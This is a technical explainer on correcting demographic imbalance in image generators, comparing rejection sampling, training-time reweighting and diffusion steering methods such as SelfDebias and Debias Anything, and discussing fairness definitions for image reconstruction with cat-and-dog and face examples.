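For a widely used model, training can easily be cheaper than rejection. In the earlier example, which averaged four draws per output, a service that returned a million images would have to generate and discard three million more. Rejection is the practical choice for a model that someone else trained, or one that will make only a few thousand images. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the cost of retraining and the need for training data as reasons to correct diffusion models during generation.

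Reweighting during training has a clearer advantage when the generator doesn't produce a group at all. Rejection can't make it produce that group, and Lee and colleagues point out that reweighting generated images during training can't either. Reweighting real images can, as the green digits show, provided the training data contains some examples of the group.

That advantage doesn't extend to losses after training, such as from EvolGAN's selection for quality, because a retrained generator's images would go through the same selection. In the earlier example of picking the best of 40 faces, doubling the group's share through training would roughly double its share after selection, but the selection would still remove most of the group's share.

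## How are diffusion models rebalanced during sampling without group labels?

A designer can rebalance a diffusion model by steering its images during sampling. Sampling starts from pure noise, which the model removes in steps, often 50 or 100. Coarse structure appears before detail. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, adding a guidance term to the model's update at each step changes the final image. The prompt-following setting described earlier is one kind of guidance, and a term that favours underrepresented groups is another.

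Steering needs no retraining, and it could avoid much of the computation that rejection wastes. *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025) points out that choosing among finished images requires running every denoising step for each image before judging it. Steering can be a good substitute when the aim is a high quality score. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), steering a single image per prompt did at least as well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as generating several and keeping the best. Balancing groups is harder because balance is a property of a set of images rather than of a single image.

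### Aiming at a target share

Steering can aim at the same distribution that rejection produces. Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*. They keep the images within each group *y* as they are and change only the group's share, from *p*(*y*) to a target *p*\*(*y*). At each step, they add this term to the score that the model learned in training:

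$$\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\sum_y p(y\mid\hat x_0)\,\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here *x*ₜ is the noisy image, *x̂*₀ is the model's current guess at the finished image, and *p*(*y* | *x̂*₀) is a classifier's probability that this guess belongs to group *y*. The fraction is the ratio of target to actual frequency from the rejection rule. The constant λ sets the strength, and in theory λ = 1 is correct.

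In practice the result is approximate, because early guesses at the finished image are blurry. One face model made 29.6% men, and the target was half. Setting the strength λ to 1 gave 41.1% men, 2 gave 52.2% and 8 gave 88.9%. The designer therefore has to try several strengths and count the men each time. Rejection sampling with an accurate classifier would have reached half without tuning, at about 1.7 draws per image.

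An earlier method used rejection only to collect training data. In *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes* (NeurIPS 2023), Gerych, Hickey and colleagues fed random noise to a pretrained generator, classified the outputs, and saved the noise vectors until they had an equal number for each group. They then trained a small network to turn ordinary noise into noise like the saved vectors.

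This method needs no real images and no retraining of the generator, but it needs a classifier for the groups and, if the classifier makes mistakes, its error rates. Suppose 70% of the images classified as circles are circles, and 10% of those classified as squares are also circles. Saving equal numbers of vectors from the two predicted groups would give 40% circles. Taking two-thirds of the vectors from the predicted circles would give 50%.

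The method brought a latent diffusion model's output closer to equal shares of three age groups, reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from 0.411 to 0.130. A KL divergence of 0 means the shares match the target. On a face GAN, the method reduced the divergence for race from 0.68 to only 0.41, and white faces remained overrepresented.

*Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) steers a whole batch at once by reducing the KL divergence between the batch's group shares and a target. This method also needs a classifier for the attribute.

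### SelfDebias: attributes found by clustering

SelfDebias also steers a batch towards target shares, but it uses clusters in place of groups. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas describe it in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It works as follows:

1. Generate 2,000 images for a prompt such as "A face of a person". Record the activations in the narrow middle layer of the denoising network, and turn each finished image into a list of numbers, its embedding, with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
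2. Train a small network to predict the CLIP embedding of the finished image from the activations. This step is necessary because clustering the raw activations did not separate men from women.
3. Cluster the predicted embeddings. The first stage picks the number of clusters that separates the images best, usually two to five. The second stage splits these clusters further, up to three levels deep, with a minimum cluster size of 5% of the images.
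4. Generate new images in batches. At each denoising step, estimate how strongly each image belongs to each cluster, average this over the batch, and adjust the activations slightly so that the averages move towards their targets.

The adjustment in the last step reduces the KL divergence between the batch's average cluster shares *P*ⱼ and the targets *U*ⱼ:

$$\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{U_j},\qquad U_j=\frac{1/(d_j+1)}{\sum_k 1/(d_k+1)}$$

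The depth *d*ⱼ is 0 for a cluster from the first stage and rises by one with each split, so finer clusters get smaller targets. This weighting does not fully cancel the effect of splitting. Suppose the first stage finds two clusters, and the second leaves one whole but splits the other twice, into four. The whole cluster has a weight of 1 and each of the four has a weight of 1/3. The target is then 43% for the whole cluster and 57% for the four combined, only because the algorithm found more structure in the cluster it split.

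Averaging over the batch also has a weakness, because a batch of faces that all lie halfway between two clusters would score as well as a batch with half its faces in each. Vardhana and colleagues do report that SelfDebias mostly moves images near the border between clusters.

### How well SelfDebias works

The table gives the fairness discrepancy (the distance between actual and equal group shares) for faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5. UCE and Balancing Act are earlier methods that require specifying which groups to balance. The last row gives the FID. Lower is better for both metrics.

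| | Unsteered | SelfDebias, two clusters | SelfDebias, more clusters | UCE | Balancing Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.317 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Race (four groups) | 0.387 | – | 0.237 | 0.254 | 0.188 |
| Age (three groups) | 0.488 | – | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| All three combined | 0.385 | – | 0.297 | 0.314 | – |
| FID | 72.4 | 70.5 | 87.1 | 69.8 to 90.0 | 70.7 to 78.9 |

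With two clusters, which happened to match gender, the share of men rose from about 28% to within a percentage point of 50%, and image quality did not decline. This gain is far larger than the one Zameshina and colleagues got from unrelated features, but the clusters here were almost the same as the target groups.

Race and age improved less, and the images got clearly worse. The discrepancy for race fell from 0.387 to 0.237, which would mean that the largest group went from about 59% of faces to 46% if the three smaller groups were equally common. Making more adjustments per denoising step doesn't seem to help. With two clusters, going from one adjustment to five left the discrepancy almost unchanged, at 0.0087, but raised the FID from 70.5 to 88.3.

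For occupations, Vardhana and colleagues reused clusters from the prompt "a photo of a person". They measured gender imbalance with a deviation ratio, which is 0 when the genders have equal shares and 1 when every image shows the same gender.

| Prompt | Unsteered | SelfDebias | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
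| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In images of doctors, the share showing the more common gender fell from 89% to 59%. The differences between SelfDebias and UCE are within the reported variation, so SelfDebias did about as well as a method explicitly set up to balance gender. The paper reports no image-quality scores for these prompts.

The evidence for a model without prompts is much more limited, consisting of one grid of eight faces in which the number of men went from two to four. Without steering, a model that generates men a quarter of the time would produce four or more in about 11% of sets of eight.

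SelfDebias takes 3.34 seconds per image, nearly 1.9 times the unsteered model's 1.78 seconds. Rejection sampling would need about 1.8 draws per image to raise the share of men from 28% to half, so steering saves no time in the case where it works best. It would save a lot of time for rarer groups, because raising a 5% cluster to half by rejection takes ten draws per image.

### Equal clusters, unequal groups

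The clusters are strata that an algorithm found, rather than ones a designer built from chosen features. As with any strata, balancing them doesn't guarantee balanced groups.

Vardhana and colleagues show sample faces from five clusters. One contains mostly men, another mostly darker-skinned people, and a third mostly people with Asian features, while the other two are mixed. If each cluster supplied a fifth of the output, and Black people made up 60% of one cluster and 5% of each of the others, their overall share would be 16%, well below the 25% needed for equal shares among four racial groups.

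Small groups may not get their own cluster. The minimum cluster size is 5%, or 100 of the 2,000 images, so a group with a 2% share, or about 40 images, is too small. The Black faces in StyleGAN2's output, at just under 5%, would also be too few.

Balancing clusters can make a group rarer. When Vardhana and colleagues used ordinary clustering to divide faces into six clusters, five fell within the larger of two main groups, and the smaller group formed the sixth. Giving each cluster an equal share would make the smaller group a sixth of the output, or 17%. If that group was men, who started at about 28%, balancing would have cut their share. Vardhana and colleagues cluster in two stages to avoid this result, but a designer without labels couldn't easily tell whether balancing had made some other group rarer.

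SelfDebias moves its strata towards equal shares, adjusted for depth, while the original method copies the shares in the training data. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", SelfDebias reduced scenes without people from 20 of 32 images to 16. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody had to think of this attribute in advance. But it is hard to say why half of the images for this prompt should include people.

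Like the 2022 method, SelfDebias depends on labels in less obvious ways. CLIP learned from captions, which often mention whether a picture shows a man, a woman or a child. Vardhana and colleagues also used gender and race discrepancies to justify their default settings, though the results varied little across the settings they tried.

Razafindralambo and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the original aim of copying the data. They trained a classifier to tell generated images from real ones by their Inception features, which FID also compares, and used its odds to steer sampling. This needs no groups or clusters. On the face dataset FFHQ, FID fell from 20.1 to 12.9, but they saw little change in the images themselves, and steering worked best when applied only at the last denoising step. By then, the earlier steps have already determined who is in the picture, so the lower FID probably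 doesn't mean that the model generated rare groups more often.

### Debias Anything: attributes named in words

In *Debias Anything*, published in October 2026, d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi let the designer name the attributes to balance instead of discovering them. To balance eyeglasses, the designer writes two sentences, "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses". SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, turns both into embeddings, and the difference between them gives a direction. The further an image's embedding lies in that direction, the more likely the person is to be wearing glasses. This requires no labeled images and no classifier trained for the attribute.

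The method has to compute this score from images that are still mostly noise. To do this, the researchers train an adapter, a small network that predicts the embedding of the clean image from the denoising network's activations. They don't apply SigLIP 2 to the model's blurry guess at the finished image because it was not trained on such images, and the guess is blurriest early on, when attributes such as gender are settled. To train the adapter, they add noise to known images and have it recover each one's embedding. Each generator needs only one adapter, which works for every attribute.

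The adapter made a large difference for eyeglasses. Without steering, about 7% of faces had them. At the strongest setting tested, steering with the adapter raised the share to 39%, while steering by the blurry guess raised it to only 15%. Image quality was best at a weaker setting, where about 27% of faces had eyeglasses.

To set the proportions, the designer gives each value of the attribute a quota. With a batch of 100 images and a target of half, 50 images must show glasses and 50 must not. Let *S*ᵢₖ be the score of image *i* for value *k*. At every step, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the assignment π that maximises

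$$\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

while meeting every quota exactly. Guidance then pushes each image towards its assigned value. If a batch of six contains one man and the target is half, the algorithm assigns "man" to him and to the two women whose scores are closest. Each image has its own goal, so a batch of in-between faces is no longer a good solution, as it could be for SelfDebias.

Strong steering tends to produce typical images. In one example, every face ended up frontal and centred. D'Audiffret and colleagues therefore add a diversity term. To compute it, they add noise to the model's current guess, denoise it again, and compare the two predicted embeddings. This moves an unusual image towards something more typical, so it changes more than a typical image, which barely changes. The term rewards a large change, which pushes images towards rarer kinds. For gender on the CelebA photographs,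 it cut the fairness discrepancy from 0.031 to 0.006 and slightly increased the variety of the images.

### Comparing the methods

The table shows results for a model trained on celebrity faces, with fairness discrepancy listed first and FID second. Race includes only Black and white, and every target proportion is half. Score Guidance is another earlier method. Both rows for Debias Anything include the diversity term.

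| Method | Information about the attribute | Gender | Race | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 0.257 / 54.9 | 0.606 / 62.8 | 0.666 / 73.9 |
| Balancing Act | Labels | 0.043 / 50.1 | 0.182 / 52.0 | 0.187 / 50.5 |
| Score Guidance | Example images | 0.001 / 64.7 | 0.012 / 65.4 | 0.075 / 66.8 |
| Debias Anything, tuned for quality | Two sentences | 0.050 / 48.7 | 0.147 / 52.7 | 0.184 / 45.2 |
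| Debias Anything, tuned for fairness | Two sentences | 0.008 / 50.0 | 0.008 / 58.0 | 0.065 / 59.8 |

Steering the model with two sentences worked roughly as well as steering it with labels or example images. FID compares the generated faces with reference photographs balanced on the attribute, so part of each FID improvement over the unsteered model comes from better proportions rather than better-looking faces.

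The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were more mixed. For four occupations, the average discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. DiffLens, which uses labelled images, did much better on gender (0.046) and age (0.049) but worse on race (0.401).

Most of the remaining gender gap came from nurses and receptionists, who were still 71% and 77% women. D'Audiffret and colleagues attribute this to the model's initial skew, citing an earlier study in which every nurse generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 was a woman. They treat the result as a limit of guidance, but it also shows an advantage over rejection sampling. If one generated nurse in 200 were a man, rejection sampling would have to generate about 58 images for each one it kept to reach the same 29% men. If the model generated no male nurses, rejection sampling could not increase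 their share at all.

Debias Anything doesn't include a direct test against SelfDebias, and the published figures are hard to compare because doctors are the only occupation in both papers. After steering, the more common gender made up 59% of doctors with SelfDebias and 51% with Debias Anything, but the prompts and scoring differed. Both papers also compare their method with Balancing Act. SelfDebias did better than Balancing Act on gender but worse on race and age, while Debias Anything did better on all three in its occupation test. These results fit the idea that clusters capture gender well and finer distinctions poorly, though the tests are too different to establish it.

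### What naming an attribute gains and loses

Naming the attribute in a sentence lets a designer set any proportion for it. Vardhana and colleagues steered a batch towards 70% men with SelfDebias, but only because one of the clusters consisted of men. A sentence can also describe a group that is too small to form a cluster, or one that no dataset labels, such as people with red hair. The exact wording seems to matter little, since five different pairs of sentences for gender, including one with "lady" and "gentleman", changed the same two faces out of six.

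The designer loses any protection for attributes that nobody thought to name. Steering a named attribute can even make the balance of unnamed ones worse. When d'Audiffret and colleagues steered most strongly for eyeglasses, the gender discrepancy rose from 0.096 to 0.343, as the more common gender went from about 57% of the faces to 74%. They noticed because they were also measuring gender, but the same shift could go unnoticed in an attribute that nobody measures.

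A designer could combine the two approaches by naming the known attributes and balancing clusters for the rest, much as Zameshina and colleagues suggested for rejection. Neither paper tests this combination. The two corrections could conflict, as they could with rejection, and each added correction might further reduce image quality.

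## Does reweighting apply with and without a context?

Reweighting is simplest without a context, because every request draws from the same distribution. Each stratum has a fixed frequency *p*′ᵢ in the generator's output and a fixed target *p*ᵢ chosen by the designer, and the draws are independent. The designer can therefore estimate the frequencies once, from as many outputs as needed, and use the same keep probabilities for every user. Because the model returns one image per request, people receive images in the shares that the rejection rule sets.

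### What a context changes

With a context *y*, such as a blurry photograph to sharpen, both frequencies depend on *y*. The target becomes *p*ᵢ(*y*), the share of stratum *i* among all the sharp photographs that would look like *y* when blurred. The generator's own frequency becomes *p*′ᵢ(*y*). Exact reweighting would need the ratio of the two for every *y*. A designer could estimate *p*′ᵢ(*y*) by running the generator on the same photograph hundreds of times, but can rarely estimate *p*ᵢ(*y*), because a given blurry photograph has only one original.

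Zameshina and colleagues say that reweighting also applies with a context, but they never tested it there. They outline an approach that checks only aggregate frequencies over many requests, and they don't specify whether the keep probabilities should change with the context. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) list the 2022 method among those for models without a context. They argue against testing for varied output when there is a context, because such a test ignores whether the output fits the input.

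The simplest approach would be to use one global set of keep probabilities *a*ᵢ for every request. The program redraws for the same photograph until it keeps an image, so for context *y* the share of stratum *i* becomes

$$\frac{a_i\,p'_i(y)}{\sum_j a_j\,p'_j(y)}$$

The denominator differs between contexts, so the average over all requests generally isn't *p*ᵢ, and the earlier proof no longer applies. If a photograph is so clear that the generator always returns an image from the same stratum, rejection can't change the result. With a keep probability of 0.25 for that stratum, the program would generate four images on average to return one from the same stratum as the first.

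*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), the tool that turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man, may have a similar problem even with very blurry photographs. It can enlarge a picture from 16×16 pixels to 1024×1024 in about five seconds. It starts from a random StyleGAN latent vector and takes 100 small steps towards a face that matches the input when shrunk. Many different faces shrink to the same 16×16 picture, so the tool could in principle return faces of several ethnicities for one input.

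Menon and colleagues looked for the source of the bias. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people and 83.4% of white people, a gap they thought too small to be the main cause. Neither searching a different region of the latent space nor trying many random starting points made an apparent difference. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black. They give no figures for the random restarts, but the result counts against rejection, which works only if repeated draws sometimes produce the missing group.

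### Three definitions of fair reconstruction

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) worked out what fairness could mean with a context in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. Let *x*\* be the original image, *x̂* the reconstruction, and *c*ᵢ a group. They define three conditions:

- **Proportional representation:** each group has the same share of the outputs as of the originals, so Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c*ᵢ) = Pr(*x*\* ∈ *c*ᵢ).
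- **Conditional proportional representation:** the same holds for every context separately, so Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c*ᵢ | *y*) = Pr(*x*\* ∈ *c*ᵢ | *y*).
- **Representation demographic parity:** members of every group have the same chance of being reconstructed as members of their own group, so Pr(*x̂* ∈ *c*ᵢ | *x*\* ∈ *c*ᵢ) is equal for all *i*.

The 2022 paper's aggregate check is proportional representation, which holds if and only if the diversity loss Δ is 0. The conditional check is stricter, and averaging it over all contexts gives the aggregate check.

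Posterior sampling satisfies the conditional version for every possible grouping at once. It draws the output at random from the posterior, the distribution of originals that could have produced *y*. If 30% of the people who would look like *y* when blurred are women, the output is a woman 30% of the time. Jalal and colleagues proved that no other method satisfies the conditional version for every grouping, because a distribution that gives every set of images the same probability as the posterior does is the posterior.

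Posterior sampling achieves this, the goal of unsupervised reweighting, without strata or group labels. However, the proof assumes that the generator has learned the true distribution of originals, and Zameshina and colleagues started from the observation that generators often don't learn this distribution.

Representation demographic parity can't hold for every grouping unless reconstruction is perfect. Suppose an algorithm correctly reconstructs 70% of White, 70% of South Asian and 70% of East Asian people, so parity holds for these three groups. If it also turns 10% of South Asians into East Asians and 10% of East Asians into South Asians, then 80% of Asians are reconstructed as Asian, and parity fails between Asian and White people. Any mistake breaks parity for some grouping, because we can always define a group that contains both the original and the wrong reconstruction.

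The choice of groups matters in practice too. In *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024) tested methods that enlarge images of faces up to 32 times. At the highest enlargement, old Asian and old non-Asian people seemed to get equal treatment under this definition, because almost none of the restored faces from either group still belonged to that group. When the researchers scored ethnicity separately from age, they found that the methods preserved ethnicity better for old non-Asian people.

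Parity can also hold while the outputs are badly skewed. Laszkiewicz and colleagues give an example in which every group has a 50% chance of correct reconstruction, but everyone from the other groups who is reconstructed incorrectly comes out as a member of one particular group. With seven groups of equal size, that group would make up half of the output instead of a seventh.

### Cats and dogs

Jalal and colleagues compared PULSE with posterior sampling on photographs of cats and dogs, whose groups are easier to define. They trained StyleGAN2 generators on different mixtures of the two, shrank test photographs to various sizes, and used a classifier to count how many animals were reconstructed as the wrong species. The table gives the errors for photographs shrunk to 8×8 pixels.

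| Cats in training data | Test photographs | PULSE: cats wrong | PULSE: dogs wrong | Posterior sampling: cats wrong | Posterior sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 50% | 500 cats, 500 dogs | 160 | 179 | 119 | 146 |
| 80% | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1 | 123 | 71 | 94 |

When 20% of the images were cats, PULSE turned most cats into dogs, so cats made up only 5% of its output. Posterior sampling made similar numbers of errors in both directions, and its output was 18% cats. For the diversity loss, Δ was 0.73 for PULSE and 0.09 for posterior sampling.

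Posterior sampling nearly passes the aggregate check, but it still turned 56% of the cats into dogs and only 12% of the dogs into cats. The rates differ because posterior sampling makes the same expected number of errors in each direction, and that number is a larger fraction of the smaller group. Equal error counts do little to help someone whose cat was turned into a dog. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge the unequal error rates as a limitation.

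The balanced generator made the error rates similar for both species, even with PULSE. This supports reweighting with a context when the designer knows the groups and can change the training data. Jalal and colleagues also proved that, for any set of non-overlapping groups, the generator's distribution can be reweighted so that posterior sampling satisfies representation demographic parity. With two groups, the weights give each group half of the total. Finding the weights requires knowing the groups, and the parity doesn't extend to other groupings.

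The test photographs always had the same mix of species as the training data, so these results don't show what happens when the two mixes differ, but the error rates allow an estimate. If people submitted equal numbers of cat and dog photographs to posterior sampling, about 28% of the outputs would be cats with the 20%-cat generator and about 53% with the balanced generator.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind on faces. They trained each method on FairFace, a racially varied collection, and on a subset of it with the skewed racial mix of common face datasets. DDRM, which approximates posterior sampling with a diffusion model, was the fairest method when trained on FairFace and the least fair when trained on the skewed subset. Jalal and colleagues' own implementation was about equally fair with either training set. This is surprising because an exact posterior sampler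 would inherit the skew, so the implementation may not approximate one closely. None of the methods was statistically fair.

Posterior sampling has become much easier since 2021. *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (2025) describes how to do it with a trained diffusion model, without retraining, by combining what the model has learned about images with a term that keeps the output consistent with the input. But a developer who aims for accuracy has a reason to use the posterior mean instead. In *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026), the posterior mean for celebrity faces was closer to the originals pixel by pixel than a single sample was (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.35 against 29.84), but it looked less realistic (an FID of 40.62 against 34.16). Aiming for accuracy has a worse effect when the choice is between groups, because the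 most accurate guess may always be the majority group.

### Correcting the generator or overriding the photograph

Jalal and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry photograph of an animal. The generator's prior, meaning its distribution before it sees any input, is 80% dogs, so the odds of a dog start at 4 to 1. A cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce this blurry photograph, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. The probability of a dog is then 2/3, so an algorithm that always returns the likelier animal returns a dog. If a cat is never more than twice as likely as a dog to produce a given photograph, the algorithm will never return a cat.

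Global weights can move the prior to half cats and half dogs. The ratios of target to model frequency are 0.5/0.8 for dogs and 0.5/0.2 for cats. Dividing both by the larger ratio gives keep probabilities of 0.25 for dogs and 1 for cats. For this photograph, these weights reduce the odds of a dog from 2:1 to 1:2, and the probability from 2/3 to 1/3.

A generator with a true 50% prior would have given the same answer. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior *p*′(*x*) times the probability *p*(*y* | *x*) that image *x* produces the blur *y*. Multiplying by a weight *w*(*x*) gives

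$$w(x)\,p'(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,\big[w(x)\,p'(x)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the generator's context-free distribution after ordinary reweighting. So if a model samples from its posterior, global weights replace its prior with a better one and leave the evidence in the photograph unchanged. The designer doesn't need *p*ᵢ(*y*) for each photograph, but does need to measure the generator's frequencies without a context, because measuring them on the delivered images gives the wrong weights.

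Suppose half of the blurred images people submit show dogs, and each image favours the right species two-thirds of the time. The generator, with its 80% prior for dogs, would return 78% dogs. Weights based on that 78% would reduce the share to 53%, while weights based on the 80% prior would reduce it to exactly 50%.

If half of the animals people submit are cats, the 80% prior for dogs is wrong and the weights correct it. If 80% are dogs, the prior is right and the weights stop the algorithm from using it. The table shows the second case, with the same blurs.

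| | Likelier animal | Posterior sampling | Weighted to 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats reconstructed as cats | 0% | 26% | 56% |
| Dogs reconstructed as dogs | 100% | 81% | 56% |
| Dogs in the output (80% in the input) | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| All animals reconstructed correctly | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Posterior sampling keeps the population's proportions, while the weights give both species the same chance of correct reconstruction. No method can do both here. Jalal and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever one group makes up more than half of the population and the inputs don't always distinguish it from the others. Someone who thinks members of a minority should be as likely as anyone else to be reconstructed correctly would choose the weights, even though they lower overall accuracy.

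The weights matter mostly for ambiguous photographs. If a photograph were 1,000 times as likely to come from a dog as from a cat, the weights would reduce the odds of a dog from 4,000 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, and the output would still almost certainly be a dog.

Reweighting with unlabelled strata increases a group's share of the faces generated from a given photograph only if, among the faces that fit that photograph, the group is more common in the underproduced strata. An association across all faces isn't enough. For example, strata based on hair colour might help restore an ethnic group's share when there is no context. But if the blurry photograph shows dark hair, every candidate face has dark hair, and these strata can't change the ethnic mix.

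### Class labels

A class label is an easier context than a photograph because there are few labels and many training images for each. A designer can treat the model as a separate generator for each label, with no context, and estimate each generator's frequencies in the usual way.

Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) studied this setting in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation*. They trained BigGAN on celebrity photographs labeled blond or not blond. Men made up 5.85% of the blond people in the data, according to the classifier used for scoring, but only 3.97% of the faces generated with the label "blond". The researchers worry that users who see men turn into women when they switch the label will think gender and blond hair are causally linked.

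Their method, FICS, uses no gender labels. They first train a classifier to recognise blond hair. The blond faces that are hard to classify are more often men, because the classifier has learned to associate blondness with women. FICS then trains the generator with a small bonus for making faces that this classifier misclassifies. Finally, it applies rejection sampling using density ratios from the GAN's discriminator.

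| Method | Men among "blond" faces |
|---|---|
| Training data | 5.85% |
| Ordinary GAN | 3.97% |
| Self-Diagnosing GAN | 5.06% |
| Rejection only | 5.02% |
| Training bonus only | 6.02% |
| FICS (both) | 6.13% |

Rejection alone recovered 56% of the shortfall. This is the most direct evidence so far that unlabelled rejection can work with a context, although the context had only two values and the method used a ratio for each image instead of strata. The training bonus had a larger effect and slightly overshot the target.

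Results varied between attributes. With the label "wearing lipstick", men made up 0.80% of the data, 0.28% of the ordinary GAN's output and 0.33% of the output with FICS. On coloured digits, where 20% of each class had the less common colour, FICS raised that colour's share of the output from 0.16% to 23.5%. The training bonus also depends on the attribute being correlated with the label. Smiling was not clearly correlated with blondness, and the classifier's errors were of little use for identifying who was smiling.

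Even a perfect match to the data would leave 94% of the blond faces female. Nam and colleagues therefore let the user choose between copying the data and aiming for a fairer distribution, which requires more information. With a target of 50% men, a version of FICS that used 4,000 gender-labelled images produced 47% men. Using the same images as an unlabelled reference set produced only 27%, still better than the 18% from the density-ratio weights of Choi and colleagues.

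### Text prompts

Text prompts bring back the problem of too many contexts, since users can type anything. SelfDebias deals with this by generating and clustering 2,000 images for a prompt, which makes sense only for prompts that many people use. *Debias Anything* compares 14 debiasing methods for diffusion models, including its own, and marks only six as having been applied both with and without a prompt.

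When a prompt names a group, the target for that group is 100%, and global weights can move the output away from that target. Suppose a user asks for an old man and the generator returns one 95% of the time. If old men are overrepresented in its output as a whole, the program might keep only a quarter of the images of old men and all the others. The share of old men would then fall to 83%, because the program would discard correct images but no mistakes. A designer could switch reweighting off for such prompts, but recognising them is difficult when nobody has listed the groups. Some prompts also imply a group without naming it, such as a request for a portrait of a medieval Japanese emperor.

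When a prompt doesn't specify a demographic group, someone has to choose the target proportions. For the prompt "a doctor", worldwide statistics, national statistics and equal shares would each give a different mix. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) propose making this choice explicit. The user can pick equal shares, enter their own proportions, or have a language model look up real-world statistics, which it returns with sources and a confidence score. The system then writes a version of the prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and generates images from these versions in the chosen proportions.

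This avoids discarding outputs, as did the prompts that specified a person's gender in the biographies test. A service that returns one image per request could pick the group at random with the target probabilities, then generate a single image.

Nizam and Davis tested their approach on 30 occupations and measured the skin tones of the faces. With ordinary prompts, one Stable Diffusion model gave dark skin to under 2% of people in high-status jobs and over 48% of people in low-status jobs. They measured the error in each set of images as the sum of squared differences between the shares of light, medium and dark skin and a target of one third each. Giving the groups in the prompts equal shares reduced the average error across occupations from 0.129 to 0.030, and the error also fell on three other image models. However, the groups were racial categories, and equal shares of those don't necessarily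 produce equal shares of skin tones, so the error partly measures how well the racial categories match the skin tones.

Two earlier methods made the balance worse than no intervention did. One of them, EntiGen, produced dark skin in 77% to 93% of images, depending on the job's status. Nizam and Davis explain that captions seldom mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect on a model, while asking for dark skin has a strong effect. The outputs can therefore miss the target even when a designer chooses it well, so the designer has to count them to check.

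Some prompts have no suitable statistics. Nobody knows the demographics of "a smiling person", so the system uses equal shares of six skin types. It does the same for "a person suspected of a crime". Arrest records exist, but Nizam and Davis argue that these records reflect policing patterns and would make a poor target. They also note that users could set a target to exclude people. When they asked for 80% Black people in high-status jobs as a stress test, 43 of 50 images had the darkest skin type. A request to leave a group out would presumably work just as well.

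Setting targets is harder for unsupervised reweighting, because its strata have no names, so the designer can't look up statistics for them. The designer still has to copy the targets from a collection of images, but now needs a suitable collection for each prompt. For a prompt about doctors, the obvious choice is the training images with "doctor" in their captions, but the targets would then reflect any stereotypes in those images.

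## Why does reweighting not carry over when the user picks from several outputs?

Many image tools generate several images per request and let the user keep one, a setting Zameshina and colleagues call user-assisted. They exclude reweighting from this setting but also say that it can be combined with generating several images. They do not explain the exclusion or describe how to combine the two. Both statements can be true, because reweighting loses its guarantee when users choose but keeps some of its benefits.

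### The user's choice changes the frequencies

The delivered frequency of a group is its share of the images that users end up with. With one image per request, this is the group's share of the generator's output. When users pick from several images, it also depends on how they choose.

Suppose reweighting makes a generator produce men and women equally often, and each request returns four faces. A user who always prefers a woman will pick a man only if all four faces are men, which happens 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the time. Women therefore make up 93.75% of the chosen faces if every user prefers women, and 6.25% if every user prefers men. Their share stays at 50% if users' choices don't depend on gender.

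Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give a formula that also covers milder preferences. Each image *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), and the user picks it with probability proportional to its appeal, *v*(*x*) = exp(*r*(*x*)). If the generator has distribution *p* and shows *k* independent images, the kept images have the distribution

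$$p_{\text{kept}}(x)=p(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{k\,v(x)}{v(x)+v(X_2)+\dots+v(X_k)}\right]$$

The expectation averages over the other *k* − 1 images on the screen, *X*₂ to *X*ₖ. It lies between 0 and *k*, so choosing from four images can at most quadruple a group's share. Rejection that uses at most four draws per image on average has the same limit. In effect, the user does a second round of rejection, with keep probabilities that the designer didn't set and doesn't know. If people choosing from four images are twice as likely to pick any given woman as any given man, the women's share rises from 50% to about 63%.

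Users' choices are unlikely to be neutral. In a leaderboard that Mannering and colleagues simulated from their participants' rankings, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, enough to win about two comparisons in three. Attractiveness also mattered more when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference than when they asked about image quality. The wording next to the images could therefore change which ones users pick, and so change the delivered frequencies.

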